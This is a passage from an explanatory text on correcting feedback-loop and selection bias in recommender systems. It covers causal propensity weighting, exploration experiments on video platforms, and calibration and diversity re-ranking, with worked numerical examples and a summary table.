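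The weighting methods above treat the records as a single batch. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct a system that keeps retraining. They estimate what the ratings would be if the recommendations had not depended on earlier ratings.

In the model, earlier ratings affect the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates. The platform can therefore calculate from those estimates how likely it was to recommend each item, and weight each rating by the inverse of that probability. It doesn't have to guess the probability from people's age or gender.

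The weights need a further adjustment if the system never recommends the same item to a user twice. Suppose there are N user-item pairs and the system has made t recommendations, one per round. If it recommended a pair in round s with probability P, the weight on that rating is

W = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P]

The term t − s makes up for the later rounds, in which the system could not have recommended the pair again. For example, suppose the system has recommended two of four films to one user, the first with a probability of 0.7 and the second with a probability of 0.1. The first film's rating gets a weight of 2.3, and the second's gets 13.3. If the system had chosen at random, both weights would be 4.

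Krauth and colleagues prove that this removes the bias on average under three conditions:

- Every item has some chance of reaching every user in at least one round.
- Recommending an item doesn't affect ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, in the same round.
- A user would respond to an item in the same way whenever it appeared.

Many recommenders fail the first condition because they always show the top-scoring items and never the others. The third condition rules out changing tastes, though Krauth and colleagues suggest modeling taste as varying over time. Their derivation also assumes that a rating is missing only because the system didn't recommend the item. If users pick from a list, their choices can still bias the data.

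The study tested the correction in two simulated environments, one based on the model of Chaney and colleagues and the other on MovieLens ratings. It compared three copies of a matrix factorisation system. The first trained on responses to its own recommendations, the second did the same with the correction, and the third trained on responses to randomly chosen items. The correction made predictions and rankings more accurate in both environments, though the copy trained on random items was usually more accurate still.

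In a separate test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction lowered the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier method reached 1.90. The simulated recommender was only ten times as likely to show a top-100 item as any other item. Real systems can favor some items far more strongly, which would make the weights less stable.

### When correction makes users more alike

In the MovieLens environment, the uncorrected loop made users' recommendations more alike than training on random data did, and the correction reduced the overlap. But in the environment based on Chaney and colleagues' model, both the corrected system and the one trained on random data homogenised users more than the uncorrected loop did.

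This is close to the cleaner test that the original simulation lacked. If feedback were the main cause of homogenisation, the copy trained on random data should have shown less of it. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenisation, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

They don't establish why. One possibility is that random ratings soon reveal which items most people like, but take much longer to reveal each person's tastes. Until then, the system would recommend the same widely liked items to everyone. The uncorrected loop makes more mistakes early on, and these could lead it to recommend different items to different users.

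The result weakens the case that the feedback itself made users more alike under repeated retraining, though it doesn't contradict the finding that they became more alike. A platform also can't judge a correction by whether it makes users less alike, because in this environment the overlap grew even though the corrected estimates were more accurate.

### Exploration

Exploration, or deliberately showing items that people may or may not like, can fill gaps in the data that weighting can't, but it makes recommendations worse at first. Suppose a music service has neglected 100 playlists, each meant for a different listener who likes her current playlist 50% of the time. Ten of the neglected playlists would please their listeners 60% of the time, and the other 90 would please theirs 40% of the time. The service gives each neglected playlist 50 trial plays, then keeps the better playlist for each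 listener.

| | Ten better playlists | 90 worse playlists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in likes during the trial | +50 | −450 | −400 |
| Change over the next 950 plays each | +950 | 0 | +950 |

(This assumes that the trial always identifies the better playlist.) Anyone who measured only the trial would conclude that exploration harms listeners.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary experiments on exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. These experiments also let the control group benefit from items that exploration uncovered for the treatment group. To prevent this, the researchers divided videos as well as users between the groups in experiments on a Google short-video platform. Exploration increased the number of videos that could find an audience, and models trained on the resulting data brought gains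 over three months.

Dividing the catalogue also leaves each group with fewer new items to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured the effect on a platform where creators post stories. When exploratory posts came from a much smaller share of creators, viewers completed 19% fewer exploratory stories and slightly more established ones. A test that divides the catalogue may therefore understate how much people would enjoy new content on the whole platform.

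Exploration could help because users like the unfamiliar items themselves or because the system learns from their responses. *PIE* (2023) tested these two effects separately and together in a four-week experiment on Facebook Watch. One group saw exploratory videos, but the model was not trained on their responses. A second group got a model trained on exploration data but saw no exploratory videos, and a third got both. The number of strong connections between viewers and creators rose by 3.5% in the third group and by no more than 0.55% in either of the others. Most of the benefit therefore required the system to both use what it had learned and keep exploring.

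Kuaishou now collects exploration data permanently. With a small fixed probability, it inserts a randomly chosen video at a random position in a user's feed. The system that Zhang and colleagues developed learns from those responses, with help from a model trained on ordinary logs. They tested it on 10% of Kuaishou's users:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched to the end | +0.277% | 0.11% to 0.45% |
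| Daily active users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Categories in which a user showed solid interest over a week | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Concentration of each session on a few categories | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Watching time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

Narrowing decreased and engagement increased, but only slightly. Someone with ten interests would gain about a hundredth of an interest. Zhang and colleagues consider the changes in retention important because mature platforms rarely improve it. The test doesn't measure utility, and it can't separate the value of the random data from that of the new model design.

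Other platforms use language models to decide what to explore. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that an exploration model is still inside the feedback loop if it learns from the logs which interests often follow one another. A language model can also draw on knowledge from outside the platform. In live experiments on a large video platform, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) found that profiles written by a language model led users to explore more new topics and brought back old interests that the recommender had neglected. On a platform with about 100 million users, *NEXT* (2026) added a model that reasons about what videos contain, and watching time rose by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. Some of these gains could come from better use of existing data rather than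 from exploration.

Exploration can also happen by accident, as it may have done in the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied.

Too much exploration wastes people's time. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes systems that start with overly optimistic assumptions about new items and update them only in batches. These systems keep showing weak items after users have rejected them, and take longer to discover good ones. Platforms usually set one level of exploration for everyone, but *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues for studying when further novelty stops being useful to users, which can happen before the usual accuracy measures collapse.

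### Re-ranking for calibration or diversity

Re-ranking keeps the system's scores but changes which items appear on the list. Calibration does this by matching the list to the mix in the user's history. If 70% of the films someone has watched are romances and 30% are action films, a calibrated list of ten has seven romances and three action films, even if the ten highest-scoring films are all romances.

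Calibration matches the mix of recommendations to the mix in a user's history. This prevents the system from exaggerating the user's main interest, but it relies on a history that the system helped to create. If Ben has watched nine thrillers and one comedy because the system mostly showed him thrillers, calibration recommends the same mix. He gets a little more variety than from a list of only thrillers, but far fewer comedies than he would like.

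Diversity re-ranking instead favours items that differ from one another. One method, the determinantal point process, gives a pair of items the score

(quality₁ × quality₂)² × (1 − similarity²)

Quality here is the system's estimate of how well an item suits the user. For Ben, the scores might be:

| Pair | Estimated quality | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thrillers | 1 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
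| A thriller and a comedy | 1 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| The same thriller and comedy, with the comedy underestimated | 1 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The re-ranking chooses the mixed pair if the system rates the comedy at 0.6, but the two thrillers if it rates the comedy at 0.3. A strong enough bias can therefore prevent the re-ranking from working. A platform could put more weight on diversity, but it would then also show more items that people actually don't like.

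*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) tested this method for ten days on about 400,000 users. The platform's own measure of diversity rose by 12% with personalised quality scores and by 15% when every item had the same score. With personalised scores, however, the click rate fell from 0.54% to 0.34%. Clicks are a poor measure of utility, but a drop of more than a third suggests that many of the added items did not appeal to people.

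User studies are more encouraging. According to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), people using a cooking and food shopping app rated calibrated and diversified recommendations significantly better than ones based only on similarity to past purchases. In another study, with 500 participants, calibrating for fairness influenced people's choices without making the recommendations seem worse. These studies measured people's impressions of the recommendations, not what they gained from them over time.

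Re-ranking might also improve the estimates indirectly. If re-ranking adds a comedy to Ben's list for variety and he watches it, the next round of training includes evidence it would otherwise have lacked. But the method picks items for variety rather than for how much the system could learn from them, so it explores haphazardly.

### Matching the correction to the bias

Weighting and exploration both assume that the recorded response is accurate. If a displayed prediction has raised a user's rating, or a click reflects temptation, giving that response more weight or collecting more like it will not make it accurate. The platform needs to ask users a different question. It could ask how an item compared with their expectations, which can remove private taste from ratings, or whether their time on the platform was well spent.

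| Source of the bias | Most suitable correction | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly rate items they like | Propensity weighting | Needs a random sample or a record of every important cause |
| Earlier recommendations shaped the training data | Krauth and colleagues' adjustment | Needs known, non-zero chances of recommending each item |
| The system stopped showing an item too soon | Exploration | Users see more poor recommendations at first |
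| Too little evidence about minority tastes | Exploration aimed at those users | Slow when each user provides little data |
| Ratings include the private tastes of those who chose the item | Asking how it compared with expectations | Users have to answer |
| Displayed predictions influence ratings | Hiding the predictions | Doesn't repair old ratings |
| Clicks reflect impulse | Surveys about value | Few responses, and people may misjudge their own interests |
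| The list exaggerates a user's main interest | Calibration or diversity re-ranking | Leaves the estimates as they were |
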